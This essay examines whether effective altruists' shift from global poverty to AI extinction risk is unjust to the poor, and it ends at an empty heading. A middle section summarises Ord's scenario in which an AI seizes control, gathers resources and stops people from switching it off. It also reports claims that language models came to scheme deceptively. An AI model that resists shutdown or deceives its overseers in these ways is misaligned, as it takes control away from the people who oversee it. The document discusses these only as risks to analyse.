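# AI Extinction Risk as a Matter of Global Justice: The Effective Altruists' Reply to Their Critics

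## What is the charge, and what do effective altruists answer?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded it, and its early work dealt largely with poverty in the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, many of them former colonies). Many members, including both founders, later turned to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. They usually justify this shift by longtermism, the view that making the long-term future go better is among the most important moral tasks of the present. Ord ranks artificial intelligence (AI) highest among the risks he has assessed.

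### The charge

Critics charge that effective altruists (EAs) deserted the global poor when they turned to AI extinction risk. They argue that this is a worry of wealthy people in Western countries, and that it takes attention and money away from people in poor countries. The philosopher Alice Crary recalls in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* that EA began with poverty in the Global South, and calls its later stress on existential dangers "theoretically unjustified and morally damaging". Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres go further and treat EA as part of a single ideology, which they call TESCREAL.

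Jecker, Atuire and colleagues made a more measured version of the charge in *AI and the falling sky* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2024). They argue that talk of extinction makes headlines and so draws attention away from harms AI already does, such as biased decisions in medicine and policing, misinformation and the loss of privacy, and from the question of who bears AI's risks and who gets its benefits. As an example from the Global South, they cite a comparison the World Economic Forum published in 2018. A typical household in the United States could produce a new piece of data every six seconds, while one in Mozambique, where roughly nine in ten people had no internet access, produced none. Developers who train AI on such data leave out Mozambicans' needs.

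Jecker and colleagues also argue that effective altruists claim to speak for all humanity without noticing their own particular standpoint. In 2022, *Time* magazine described the typical effective altruist as a white man in his twenties with a university degree, living in North America or Europe. A 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics found that the United States and Britain together accounted for more than a third of the principles, while no African or South American country appeared. Jecker and colleagues quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan: "why invest in anti-malarial nets when there's a robot apocalypse to halt?" They also point to other ethical starting points, among them the African ethic of *ubuntu*, which begins from ties of community and allows some partiality towards people now living.

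Jecker and colleagues want people to take the risk that AI could end humanity seriously, alongside other risks. In a companion blog post, *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues ask for a focus "not just on AI safety but on AI justice". They have good evidence about who writes the guidelines and who is missing from them. Their evidence of diversion is weaker, since the paper does not measure whether attention or money has moved from present harms to extinction.

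### The reply

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) begins his answer with his own career, writing that he came to the subject of extinction "only reluctantly". He had worked on global health and poverty, and had advised the World Health Organization and the World Bank on the ethics of health. He worked out that his money could do hundreds of times as much good for people in poverty as for himself, so he pledged to give away at least a tenth of his earnings for life. He then founded Giving What We Can. By 2020 its members had pledged more than £1 billion over their lifetimes. The future seemed abstract by comparison, but he turned to it because he concluded that the risks to it were as real and urgent as present suffering, and more neglected, and that future people may be even more powerless to protect themselves than "the dispossessed of our own time".

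Plant (2023) recounts in a sceptical review, *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, that MacAskill too once thought effective altruism meant focusing on the global poor, until others persuaded him of longtermism. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) makes the case for longtermism in political terms. He calls future people "utterly disenfranchised" because they cannot vote, lobby, stand for office, trade with anyone alive today, write to a newspaper or march in the street. He presents longtermism as an extension of the ideals of the civil rights and women's suffrage movements, which sought recognition and influence for people who lacked power. He admits that the comparison is limited because nobody can give real political power to people who do not yet exist, so the living can at most act as their trustees.

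Neither Ord's introduction nor MacAskill's opening chapter, where each sets out his case for the general reader, contains the words "global justice". Ord does mention injustice, which he says humanity would have time to end in a long future. Reading them as making a claim about global justice is therefore a reconstruction. It is a fair one, given the groups they place future people alongside, but it combines three arguments that rest on different premises.

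The argument from shared fate is the simplest. Extinction would kill everyone now alive, the poor included, so work to prevent it is work on their behalf too. The mathematician Timothy Gowers gives the sum in a blog post of October 2026. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1%, writes Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. Expected lives saved means the number of lives at stake multiplied by the change in the probability of losing them:

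8.3 billion × 0.001 = 8.3 million

MacAskill notes that more than 40% of the world's people live on less than $5.50 a day. At that share, they would account for over three million of the eight million. The calculation includes no future people, so one can accept it while rejecting longtermism altogether. Yet neither founder leads with this argument. The dedication of *The Precipice* instead emphasizes that the actions of the living may decide humanity's fate.

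MacAskill relies mainly on the argument that future people have no voice. If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammalian species, about a million years, and the population stays at its present size, some eighty trillion people will live in the future, ten thousand for every person now alive. On this view, a group that large with no representation has a stronger claim to attention than any other. Ord argues similarly, in a passage that Jecker and colleagues quote, that neglecting the future privileges "a tiny minority of humans over the overwhelming majority yet to be born". The argument depends on counting people who may never exist, a step that both Plant and Jecker and colleagues contest.

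Another reply appeals to impartiality, the argument that comes through most strongly in Ord's account of his own career. Someone who gives to buy malaria nets for strangers has already decided that distance does not reduce the worth of a life. MacAskill applies the same idea to time. In his example, a hiker drops a glass bottle on a trail and a child later cuts herself on the pieces. The hiker's duty is the same whether this happens in a week or in a century. On this account, effective altruists support malaria nets and AI safety out of the same impartial concern, and donations through GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs money to health programmes in poor countries, are evidence that this concern is sincere. MacAskill still allows people to give extra weight to family, friends, fellow citizens and those who have benefited them, and asks only that future people matter significantly.

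MacAskill's favourite example, clean energy, suggests that the present and the future need not compete for the same money. Clean energy protects the climate in the long term, and it also cuts the air pollution from fossil fuels that kills about 3.6 million people a year, while cheaper energy raises living standards in poorer countries. AI safety has no such obvious benefit for a family in Mozambique this year. According to Jecker and colleagues, MacAskill has conceded that longtermism supports moving resources from present concerns such as global poverty to preventing existential risk. The critics are therefore right that longtermism favours this shift, and effective altruists have to reply that it is justified.

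A version of that reply comes from the political left. In *The socialist case for longtermism*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2022) argues against associating longtermism with billionaire philanthropy and says the idea is perfectly compatible with a socialist worldview. Socialists want to move power and resources from a ruling class to the mass of working people. Lovely asks them to notice that the living also hold power over those not yet born, which socialists already recognise when they talk about climate change. He also uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of the broken bottle, and concludes that socialists should no more discount people distant in time than people on the other side of the world. Nikhil Venkatesh later argued in an academic article, *Capitalism and the Very Long Term*, that concern for long-term welfare gives some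 support to anticapitalism. These essays weaken the claim that longtermism must serve the rich, but they do not address the complaint about who leads and funds the movement.

### How AI could end or fix the human future

In the scenario Ord finds most plausible, an AI system seizes control. Developers have only imperfect methods for giving a system the goal they intend, and they may not even be aiming at human values. Ord mentions builders who want to win wars or maximise profits. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so a system more capable than people would have reason to acquire resources and prevent people from switching it off. Once it had enough power, people could not correct or stop it, and they might die because they stood in its way or because it used the things they need for something else. Ord also describes people gradually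 handing over decisions until inhuman values shape most of the future, and people deliberately misusing very powerful systems.

The last two need not kill anybody. Ord counts any failed world that cannot recover as an existential catastrophe, and MacAskill worries about a single totalitarian regime controlling the planet. As Plant summarises the book, MacAskill thinks that people can still shape civilisation but that it may soon become fixed in whatever form they leave it, and that AI with general human-level abilities could make this happen soon. A regime whose soldiers, police and officials were machines would not be threatened by mutiny or the death of its founder. Its values, good or bad, could last indefinitely, and the risk is that bad ones would be locked in. Lock-in bears on the argument from shared fate because the poor would survive it, and how they fared would depend on whose values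 had prevailed.

In 2020 Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause within the next hundred years at one in six. AI accounted for more than half of that risk, at one in ten. He gave engineered pandemics one in thirty, and nuclear war and climate change one in a thousand each. These were personal judgements, which he thought could easily be off by a factor of three in either direction. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a post by MichaelA, points out that Ord's book leaves unclear whether the one in ten includes misuse and a gradual loss of human control, or only AI seizing control. Either way, the figure is not simply the probability that everyone dies.

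Ord has since revised the reasons for his estimate more than the estimate itself. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he said that none of his figures had moved that far and that the picture for AI was mixed. Language models had replaced the game-playing agents he had in mind when he wrote the book. He found it partly reassuring that these models did not inherently pursue goals and had absorbed a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong. He was concerned about a race among the largest companies on Earth, but noted that governments had begun to take the danger seriously. Part of his reassurance had gone by November 2025, when he described in a podcast interview, *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, how further training had led language models to seek goals and even to scheme deceptively.

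AI extinction risk reached the general news in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News, 2026) reported that a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that "we all die" at about 50%. By contrast, a panel of automated forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%, according to *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026).

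These figures cover different events and different deadlines, so the difference between Ord's one in ten and Irving's one in two does not show a trend. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that there are no data behind such percentages and repeats the charge that they distract from what is really going on. Harford agrees that AI is distracting people from other dangers, including nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. The argument from shared fate has a more awkward gap, because expected lives saved depend on how far a given piece of work would lower the risk, and the forecasts estimate only the risk's size.

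### Three tests of global justice

Global justice is what people owe one another across borders. Three tests make this idea specific enough to apply to the effective altruists' reply. Effective altruists themselves start from one of the tests, equal concern, and their critics insist on the other two.

An argument or policy passes the test of equal concern if it gives the same weight to each person's interests, whatever their country, wealth or race. A donor who valued a life in London above one in Lagos would fail it. Whether the test also covers people who do not yet exist is disputed, and even MacAskill does not claim that their interests deserve equal weight.

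Fair shares of risk and benefit is a test of how a technology's gains and dangers are distributed. It rules out arrangements in which some people get the gains while others bear most of the danger, or in which a group bears its share of the danger but gets little in return. A policy can count everyone's interests equally and save a large total of expected lives, yet still do badly on this test, because the total leaves out how the risks and benefits are divided.

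The remaining test is that people whose lives a decision puts at stake should have a say in it, either directly or through representatives they can hold to account. Future people cannot take part, so MacAskill proposes trustees to act for them. People in poor countries can take part, though no African or South American country appeared in the 2019 review of AI ethics guidelines.

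## Is a danger to everyone also an injustice to the poor?

### The price of a life

More than four in five people live in low- and middle-income countries. If AI killed everyone, about 6.8 billion of the dead would be from those countries. A donor who gives everyone equal concern must count those deaths in full, along with the deaths that the same money could prevent in other ways. The argument from shared fate therefore depends on how much it costs to save a life in each way.

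Suppose that a malaria programme can save a life for $5,000. Then $1 billion saves 200,000 people. With the world's population at 8.2 billion, slightly below the figure Gowers used, the same sum spent on AI safety matches this if it lowers the probability of extinction by:

200,000 ÷ 8.2 billion = about 1 in 41,000

To save as many expected lives as malaria nets, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to reduce the risk of extinction by roughly 0.0024 percentage points. If the reduction is ten times smaller, the money saves only 20,000 expected lives, at $50,000 each, and nets would save ten times as many. If it is ten times larger, each life costs $500 and AI safety saves ten times as many as nets. Changing whom or what the donor counts matters much less. A donor who counted only people in low- and middle-income countries would need a reduction of about 0.0029 percentage points. One who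 counted years of life, and assumed that a child saved from malaria gains sixty years while the average living person has forty left, would need about 0.0037.

No trial measures the size of the reduction. Researchers can give nets to some villages before others and compare the deaths, but they cannot run a similar test for extinction. Effective altruists point out that the reduction they need is small compared with the danger they perceive. If the chance of extinction were one in ten, $1 billion would only have to remove about one part in 4,100 of it. That makes the claim believable, but it is still a guess about what the money does. One figure that has circulated among effective altruists, $100 million for each 0.01 percentage point of risk removed, implies a price of about $120 per living person saved. But it began as a proposal for what funders should be willing to pay, and nobody has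 shown that they can reduce the risk at that price. Early spending probably also achieves more than later spending, and some safety research may add to the danger by making AI systems more useful, which speeds up their development.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the larger sums that include future people. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he argues that longtermists often work with the total risk over humanity's whole future, when they should ask how much an action lowers the risk in a given period. He adds that they ignore background risk, the chance that something else ends humanity later, and neglect how populations change. Background risk can greatly reduce the stakes. If humanity faced a 20% chance of extinction in every century, it would survive four more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk completely would raise that to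 five, a gain of one century rather than the million years in MacAskill's example.

Longtermists can reply that the danger is unusually high now and will fall sharply if humanity gets through the next century or so, an idea they call the "time of perils". Much of their case then depends on whether this is true. The argument from present lives is simpler to defend because it doesn't count later centuries, which background risk could cut short. Thorstad's point about periods still applies, because work that makes AI safer in 2100 comes too late for most people alive today.

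### What Americans would pay

MacAskill has used a much larger number. In March 2025 he took part in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written debate that Tremlett (2025) hosted on the EA Forum, effective altruists' discussion website. MacAskill noted that the US government values a statistical life at around $10 million, based on what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of death. He concluded that the United States as a whole would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country. For a population of about 340 million, the amount works out to $3.4 trillion.

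Willingness to pay is a poor measure of equal concern because it rises with income. People with little money can give up little of it, however much they want to live. If willingness to pay were proportional to income, a country with a fiftieth of American income would value a life at $200,000, and a death there would count for a fiftieth as much as an American death. At the $5,000 per life in the malaria example, it would be worth spending $41 billion to remove a 0.1-percentage-point risk for the entire world. The American figure is at least 24 times as large, though it covers only about 4% of the world's people.

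MacAskill used the figure to show how much hidden demand for protection exists, not to rank lives, and he did not expect anyone to spend such amounts. Others doubted even that use. One observed that governments spend far more per life on air safety than on preventing disease, and Tremlett argued that officials designed the number for much smaller trade-offs.

MacAskill expects rich societies to pay for protection from extinction as the danger becomes clearer, and infers that altruists should look harder at long-term problems that nobody else will fund. If he is right about the demand, the same reasoning also favours funding malaria prevention, which is awkward for the reply to the critics. Americans have a selfish reason to prevent their own extinction but almost none to prevent malaria in Mozambique, where the people at risk have little money to spend on prevention. A donor who wants to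 help the poorest people might therefore leave AI safety to those who can afford to fund it.

### Small risks against certain deaths

All these calculations add up tiny reductions in risk across billions of people. In *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022), the philosopher Emma Curran denies that such totals alone determine what anyone ought to do. She imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either pay to treat ten dying patients or fund AI security research. Each of the 100 million people in a country has a one-in-a-million chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, and the research would halve that chance. In expectation, the research would save fifty lives and the treatment ten. On the moral views Curran defends, Arthur should still treat the patients.

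Curran starts from the idea that many small complaints cannot outweigh one grave complaint. A bystander who can stop a train before it kills an unconscious man should stop it, however many passengers will be late, since no passenger suffers the sum of all the delays. She then argues that a tiny risk of death is also a small complaint. In her example, Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a road. Crossing carries a very small risk that a car will kill him, but he ought to cross anyway. If Harry may not weigh his tiny risk against the child's likely death, then none of the 100 million people may weigh theirs against the deaths of the ten patients.

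Curran rejects the obvious answer that fifty real people would die without the research, because this would be true only if each person's risk were independent of everyone else's. An AI catastrophe kills the whole country or nobody, so there is no outcome in which fifty people die. Arthur can be almost certain that his research money will save no one. Since her example involves only living people, the objection applies to the argument from shared fate as well as to longtermism. Curran has since published the objection in a journal article, *Longtermism and aggregation*.

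Malaria nets differ somewhat from the treatment for Arthur's patients, because nobody knows which child a net will save. At an assumed $5 per net, the roughly $5,000 it takes to save a life buys a thousand nets, so each net has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a death. That is still about forty times the reduction in risk that each person would get from AI safety in the break-even case. The larger difference between nets and AI safety is that malaria deaths are mostly independent of one another, so a donor who pays for millions of nets can be confident of saving many children.

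In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran gives the most troublesome case against her own view. A volcano above a city of ten million people has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing them all. A government can pay for engineering works to remove the danger, or it can save one patient, Donald, who will die without an expensive treatment. Most people think it should deal with the volcano. But the reasoning that favours Arthur's patients seems to favour Donald too, and Curran admits that this would be hard to accept.

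Curran suggests that a government can justify protection against natural disasters as a whole programme. No single project is likely to save anyone, but disasters are common enough that the programme almost certainly will. She also points out that a well-designed evacuation plan works if the volcano erupts, so its chance of saving lives grows over time. By contrast, people do not know whether their actions to protect the far future will work at all. She concedes that her defence struggles with a programme that has only a 70% chance of saving lives, and that it could justify a useless project because it is part of a useful programme.

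Tomi Francis's *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (2024) gives the best answer to Curran. It starts from the same moderate position, that a serious harm can outweigh any number of trivial ones, but argues that people should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to a great many others rather than save a few from certainly suffering the same harm. The volcano case makes this conclusion hard to reject. It also suggests the reply is stronger for governments than for individual donors. Everyone would have a substantial claim to a treaty or law that cut the chance of extinction by several percentage points, but almost no claim to a donation that cut it by one part in 410,000.

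### When future people enter the sum

The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns objects that once trillions of possible future people enter the calculation, a tiny change in their prospects outweighs present injustices such as hunger and exploitation. The objection is about equal concern as well as arithmetic. If each person counts the same and nearly all people live in the future, those living in poverty today hardly affect the result. Longtermists can answer that the future really is that large, but a total of well-being leaves out how people wrong one another and what they owe each other.

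The economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden question whether the large number of future people favours preventing extinction. In their 2025 chapter *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, they accept that future people count equally and that most people will live in the far future, but they reject the common assumption that the population recovers from any catastrophe short of extinction. If a nuclear war killed half of the world's people and destroyed half of its capital, such as factories and housing, the survivors would still have the same amount of capital per person. In standard economic models, they would therefore earn the same wages and each have as many children as before, so the population would permanently stay half as large as it would otherwise have been.

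The same reasoning applies in reverse to saving lives. Alexandrie and Eden combine a malaria net programme, at $5,000 per life saved, with a transfer of $40,000 in capital per person to the region where they live. The total cost is $45,000 per person, so $100 permanently raises the world's population by a tiny fraction. Multiplying that fraction by an estimated 10²⁴ future lives gives about 275 billion extra lives, more than a thousand times what Hilary Greaves and MacAskill estimated for $100 spent on preventing pandemics.

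Alexandrie and Eden do not recommend acting on this number, which depends on one model of family size holding indefinitely. They use it to show that preventing extinction is not necessarily the best use of money, even for a longtermist. Robeyns's objection still applies, because the people who receive the nets and capital would matter mainly as the ancestors of others.

### Who makes the danger and who gets the benefits

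The effective altruists' reply is stronger when it argues that the benefits and risks of AI are shared unfairly. A few companies, mostly in the United States, build the most capable AI systems. Their investors and staff stand to make fortunes, and their customers get the products first. A farmer in Mozambique without internet access benefits little, yet if the systems escape human control, he dies with everyone else. Climate change is a familiar example of the same injustice, in which people are exposed to a danger they did little to cause.

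Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, make this argument on behalf of people in the Global South. They consider mass death there "particularly unjust" when the technology that causes it was developed in richer countries and mainly benefits those countries. They add that extinction would violate the care for future generations in the traditions of many communities there. Their paper, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, is evidence against the claim that only Westerners worry about extinction, though it comes from within the field, since Abungu is affiliated with Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

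The fair-shares test also applies to who should pay. If a company endangers everyone for profit, the company and the governments that license it should bear the cost of making its product safe. When a donor moves money from malaria nets to AI safety, people in poor countries bear the risk and also lose the nets. The test therefore supports strict duties for AI companies more clearly than a change in what charities fund.

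The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped to establish existential risk as a subject, has given a reason to think the poor might want AI sooner. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people now alive and asks when they would gain from superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that such a system might cure. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because it would stop ageing. Launching it immediately, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if:

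(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. In Bostrom's later models, which allow for caution and for safety research that makes waiting worthwhile, the best delay is usually much shorter than advocates of a long pause want.

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not live long enough to benefit from a later one. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, therefore shortens the best delay. He acknowledges that poor countries have younger populations, which favours waiting, but replies that their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. Giving priority to the worst off would favour a longer delay if years beyond about seventy added little to a life, but he rejects that view for a world in which medicine could restore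 old people to youthful health.

His conclusion relies on poor people receiving the cures, but Bostrom's paper does not cover how the benefits would be divided between countries. That division can greatly change how much risk is worth taking for people in poor countries. Suppose superintelligence added only 20 years to a life. If everyone received them, a launch would raise life expectancy at any risk below 33%. If only one in ten people in poor countries received them, average life expectancy there would rise from 40 years to 42, and the highest acceptable risk would fall to about 5%, half the chance Ord gives to an AI catastrophe of any kind. If nobody there received them, no risk would be worth taking. With the promised 1,400 years, however, even a one-in-a-hundred chance of receiving them would justify a risk of about 25%.

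The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for rushing ahead, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis does not support any particular policy, and in an online discussion, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not endorse the paper's focus on existing people all things considered. The paper also gives no reason to stop funding AI safety. In his models, research that lowers the risk without causing delay helps everyone, and he favours moving quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible and then perhaps pausing briefly to make it safe. The paper is more of a problem for campaigners who want to stop AI for decades, since they would have to explain to people with short life expectancies why they should wait.

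Extinction is only one of six dangers that Abungu and colleagues describe, and the other five fall more heavily on the Global South. Companies could automate the telephone and computer work they now outsource to poorer countries. Cheap autonomous weapons could make existing wars deadlier. Rulers could use AI agents to watch their opponents constantly, in countries whose courts are often too weak to stop them. People in Brazil, India and South Africa report more trust in AI than people in richer countries, which may make them easier to manipulate. Systems trained mainly on Western text and corrected to suit Western preferences could push other cultures aside. The paper bases these forecasts on present weaknesses and does not estimate how likely any of them is. *Priorities for Africa* (Tombe, 2026) similarly finds that African countries are more exposed to AI's harms and have less influence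 over its development.

Lasting authoritarianism is a form of lock-in. In the 2025 debate, MacAskill judged lock-in "quite a bit more likely than extinction" this century, although another participant, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, thought extinction at least as likely as lock-in. If MacAskill is right, research that kept AI firmly under its owners' control could prevent extinction and still leave the poor exposed to lock-in, the more likely catastrophe.

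## What have effective altruists done for the poor, and has AI taken the money?

### How GiveWell prices a life

The break-even comparison between AI safety and malaria nets assumed that nets save a life for $5,000. That is close to GiveWell's estimate, which combines good trial evidence with a lot of judgement.

GiveWell starts from randomised trials in which researchers gave insecticide-treated nets to some people and not to others. Across the trials, distributing nets cut malaria cases by 45%. GiveWell makes several adjustments to estimate the effect of sleeping under a net rather than just receiving one, including an adjustment for mosquitoes' growing resistance to insecticide. For Uganda, it estimates that sleeping under a net for a year makes a young child 51% less likely to die of malaria.

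The next step is to work out how many children a donation protects. The worked example in GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) is a grant of $1 million for nets in Uganda. Each net costs $4.25 to buy and deliver. People use about 63% of the nets, each net in use covers 1.8 people, and 17% of the population is under five. It therefore costs about $22 to protect one more young child, and the grant protects about 45,000. Since a net lasts around two years, that makes about 89,000 years of protection. Without nets, malaria and the illnesses it makes worse would kill 0.64% of these children each year, so the number of deaths prevented is:

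89,000 × 0.0064 × 0.51 = about 290

This gives a cost of roughly $3,400 per life. GiveWell then reduces the benefit by 32% because other funders might have paid for some of the nets without the grant. That adjustment alone raises the cost to $5,000, which matches GiveWell's final figure for Uganda.

The death rate is one of the least reliable numbers in the calculation, because few countries with malaria keep reliable records of why people die. GiveWell assumes that for every death recorded as malaria, the disease contributes to another 0.75 deaths recorded under other causes, and calls this a highly uncertain guess. Its staff think the true rate in Uganda is probably between 0.3% and 0.9%. At the bottom of that range, saving a life would cost more than twice as much.

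GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the average cost of saving a life, for grants made from 2022 to 2024, at $5,500 with mosquito nets, $4,000 with preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 with cash rewards for vaccinating babies and $3,500 with vitamin A supplements.

In 2023 GiveWell admitted that it had done too little to check its predictions afterwards. It did more checking before it made its largest grant, $276 million for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, announced in August 2026. Its researchers compared nearby households on opposite sides of a provincial border, where only one side had recently received nets. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* reports that net campaigns reduced both malaria infections and child deaths. GiveWell had also paid an independent researcher to repeat the analysis and was still reviewing the results. It expects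 the grant to prevent about 67,000 deaths, one for every $4,100.

GiveWell made $418 million in grants in 2025, or $427 million including gifts that donors made directly to its recommended charities, and it expects the year's programmes to save about 86,000 lives (*Metrics Report 2025*, 2026). Over nineteen years, it has directed more than $1 billion to malaria prevention, which it estimates will save more than 235,000 lives. Both figures for lives saved are forecasts from models like the one for Uganda, not counts of survivors. But even if the malaria estimate were five times too high, the programmes would save 47,000 people, most of them young children.

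### Wenar's objection

The philosopher Leif Wenar thinks such figures mislead donors. In *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, published in *Wired* in 2024, he argued that charity evaluators advertise the lives aid saves and leave out the harm it does. For example, some people use bed nets to catch fish, which could deplete the stocks their neighbours depend on. Wenar compares aid to a drug with known side effects. He doesn't claim that it fails, but he objects when people in aid talk as if they only improve poor people's lives.

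GiveWell replied in the comments under *Linkpost* (2024), an EA Forum discussion of the article, that its recommendations already allow for side effects and that most of Wenar's information was available on GiveWell's website. The reply holds up fairly well on fishing. GiveWell assumes that people do not use 37% of the nets as intended, so its estimate already counts nets used for fishing as saving nobody. But its summary of the Uganda estimate combines extra benefits and downsides in a single adjustment, which raises the programme's value by 38%. A donor who reads only the summary can't tell how much GiveWell has allowed for harm, so Wenar has a point about presentation.

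Wenar has less of a point about whether to give. If side effects cancelled a tenth of the benefit, the cost of saving a life with nets would rise from $5,500 to about $6,100. Nets would be a bad idea only if the harm were about as large as the benefit. John Q (2024), in *Wenar on why you shouldn’t try to help poor people*, calls the harm from fishing with the nets trivial beside the lives saved. A commenter on Wenar's later *Open Letter to Young EAs* wrote that he asks donors to imagine the people their gifts might hurt, but not the children who will die if they give nothing.

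In *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, Schliesser (2024) raises a broader objection that is harder to answer with numbers. He is willing to assume that GiveWell does more good than harm, but points out that South Korea became rich within a generation mainly for reasons other than foreign charity. He thinks fairer trade, freer migration and better institutions might do more for the poor over time than donations. He also complains that effective altruists ignore how people became poor, which keeps reparations off the agenda. GiveWell's record is good evidence of equal concern for people in poor countries, but it does not show that they are getting what they are owed.

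### Where the money went

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder linked to EA. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. By the end of 2025, Coefficient Giving had committed more than $1 billion to programmes that GiveWell recommends. On GiveWell's estimates, this funding has saved over 100,000 lives, according to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025). Coefficient Giving has also funded AI safety since 2015, so its budget is a good place to check whether AI has taken money from the poor.

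In 2022 the funder committed $350 million to GiveWell's recommendations. In 2023 it cut this to $100 million a year for the next three years. Berger and Oehlsen, who announced the decision, said the funder's assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021. They said its staff had also found better uses for money elsewhere in global health and wellbeing, including work on air pollution in South Asia and on governments' aid policy. It was also reconsidering how much to spend on global catastrophic risks, partly because there were more good opportunities to reduce them.

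The funder had less money and more good options, so it raised its funding bar, the minimum good per dollar it requires to make a grant. In 2022 a health programme had to save a year of healthy life for less than about $90. After the change, the limit was $50, and many of the programmes GiveWell would have funded with extra money no longer qualified.

Berger and Oehlsen did not mention AI, but AI safety belongs to the catastrophic risks portfolio, and they acknowledged that the new plans left less for global health than they had expected. This is the best evidence that AI displaced money for the poor, though they did not say how much of the cut was due to AI. If the GiveWell commitment had fallen only in line with assets, it would have been roughly $233 million a year, or $700 million over three years. The actual total was $400 million lower. At $5,000 per life, that $400 million could have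 saved 80,000 people. But some of it went to other health and development work, and the 2022 commitment was unusually large.

Spending on AI rose quickly over the same period. The table compares the GiveWell commitments with those for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and setting up organisations to work on the subject). The AI figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

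| Year | GiveWell's recommendations | AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $100 million | $168 million |
| 2025 | $100 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | $1 billion | on track for over $1 billion |

By 2025, Coefficient Giving's AI funding had doubled while its allocation to GiveWell stood still. In July 2026, it raised that year's planned funding for GiveWell's programmes from $175 million, a little over a tenth of its expected giving, to $1 billion. It also halved its cost-effectiveness bar, so a programme now qualifies if it saves a year of healthy life for $100. In August, it paid $212 million of a $276 million joint grant for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which it described as its largest ever (Coefficient Giving, 2026). Its largest AI safety grant was $160 million, for a new research organisation called Resolution.

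Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls the increase for GiveWell a "one-off surge rather than a new steady state". The funder is giving more now mainly because it expects much more money for global health in the next few years, from Good Ventures and from others. It would rather save lives now, while doing so is cheaper, and give charities time to grow. Its belief that AI may progress rapidly is a secondary reason for giving to the poor sooner. If AI makes the world much richer, poor countries will need less charity later, so donations do more good today.

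The simplest version of the displacement charge, that AI funding grew while help for the poor shrank, is therefore false for 2026. The additional $825 million is about twice the $400 million gap from 2023 to 2025, although it comes too late for children who died in those years.

Each dollar spent on AI safety could still have been spent on something else. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) acknowledges "some zero-sum budget decisions" between its funds. At $100 for each year of healthy life, the $1 billion for AI safety could have bought ten million such years. If saving a child adds sixty healthy years, that is about 167,000 lives. The true number would be somewhat lower, because the best health programmes are funded first and each further dollar achieves less. But effective altruists cannot say that global health has run out of uses for money. GiveWell's *Looking Ahead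 to the Next Generation of Malaria Tools* appears alongside plans for at least $2.5 billion in new malaria grants from 2027 to 2032, and more than $1 billion for other programmes in 2027 alone. To justify the AI grants, effective altruists have to argue that the grants do more good than those programmes, which depends on how much the grants reduce the risk, the unknown in the break-even example.

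Coefficient Giving is also only one donor. Individuals and family foundations gave 84% of the $616 million that GiveWell raised in 2025, a record year. But they do not always make up for a large funder's cuts. In 2023 GiveWell expected to raise $421 million from other donors in 2024, but it received $307 million.

### Careers and attention

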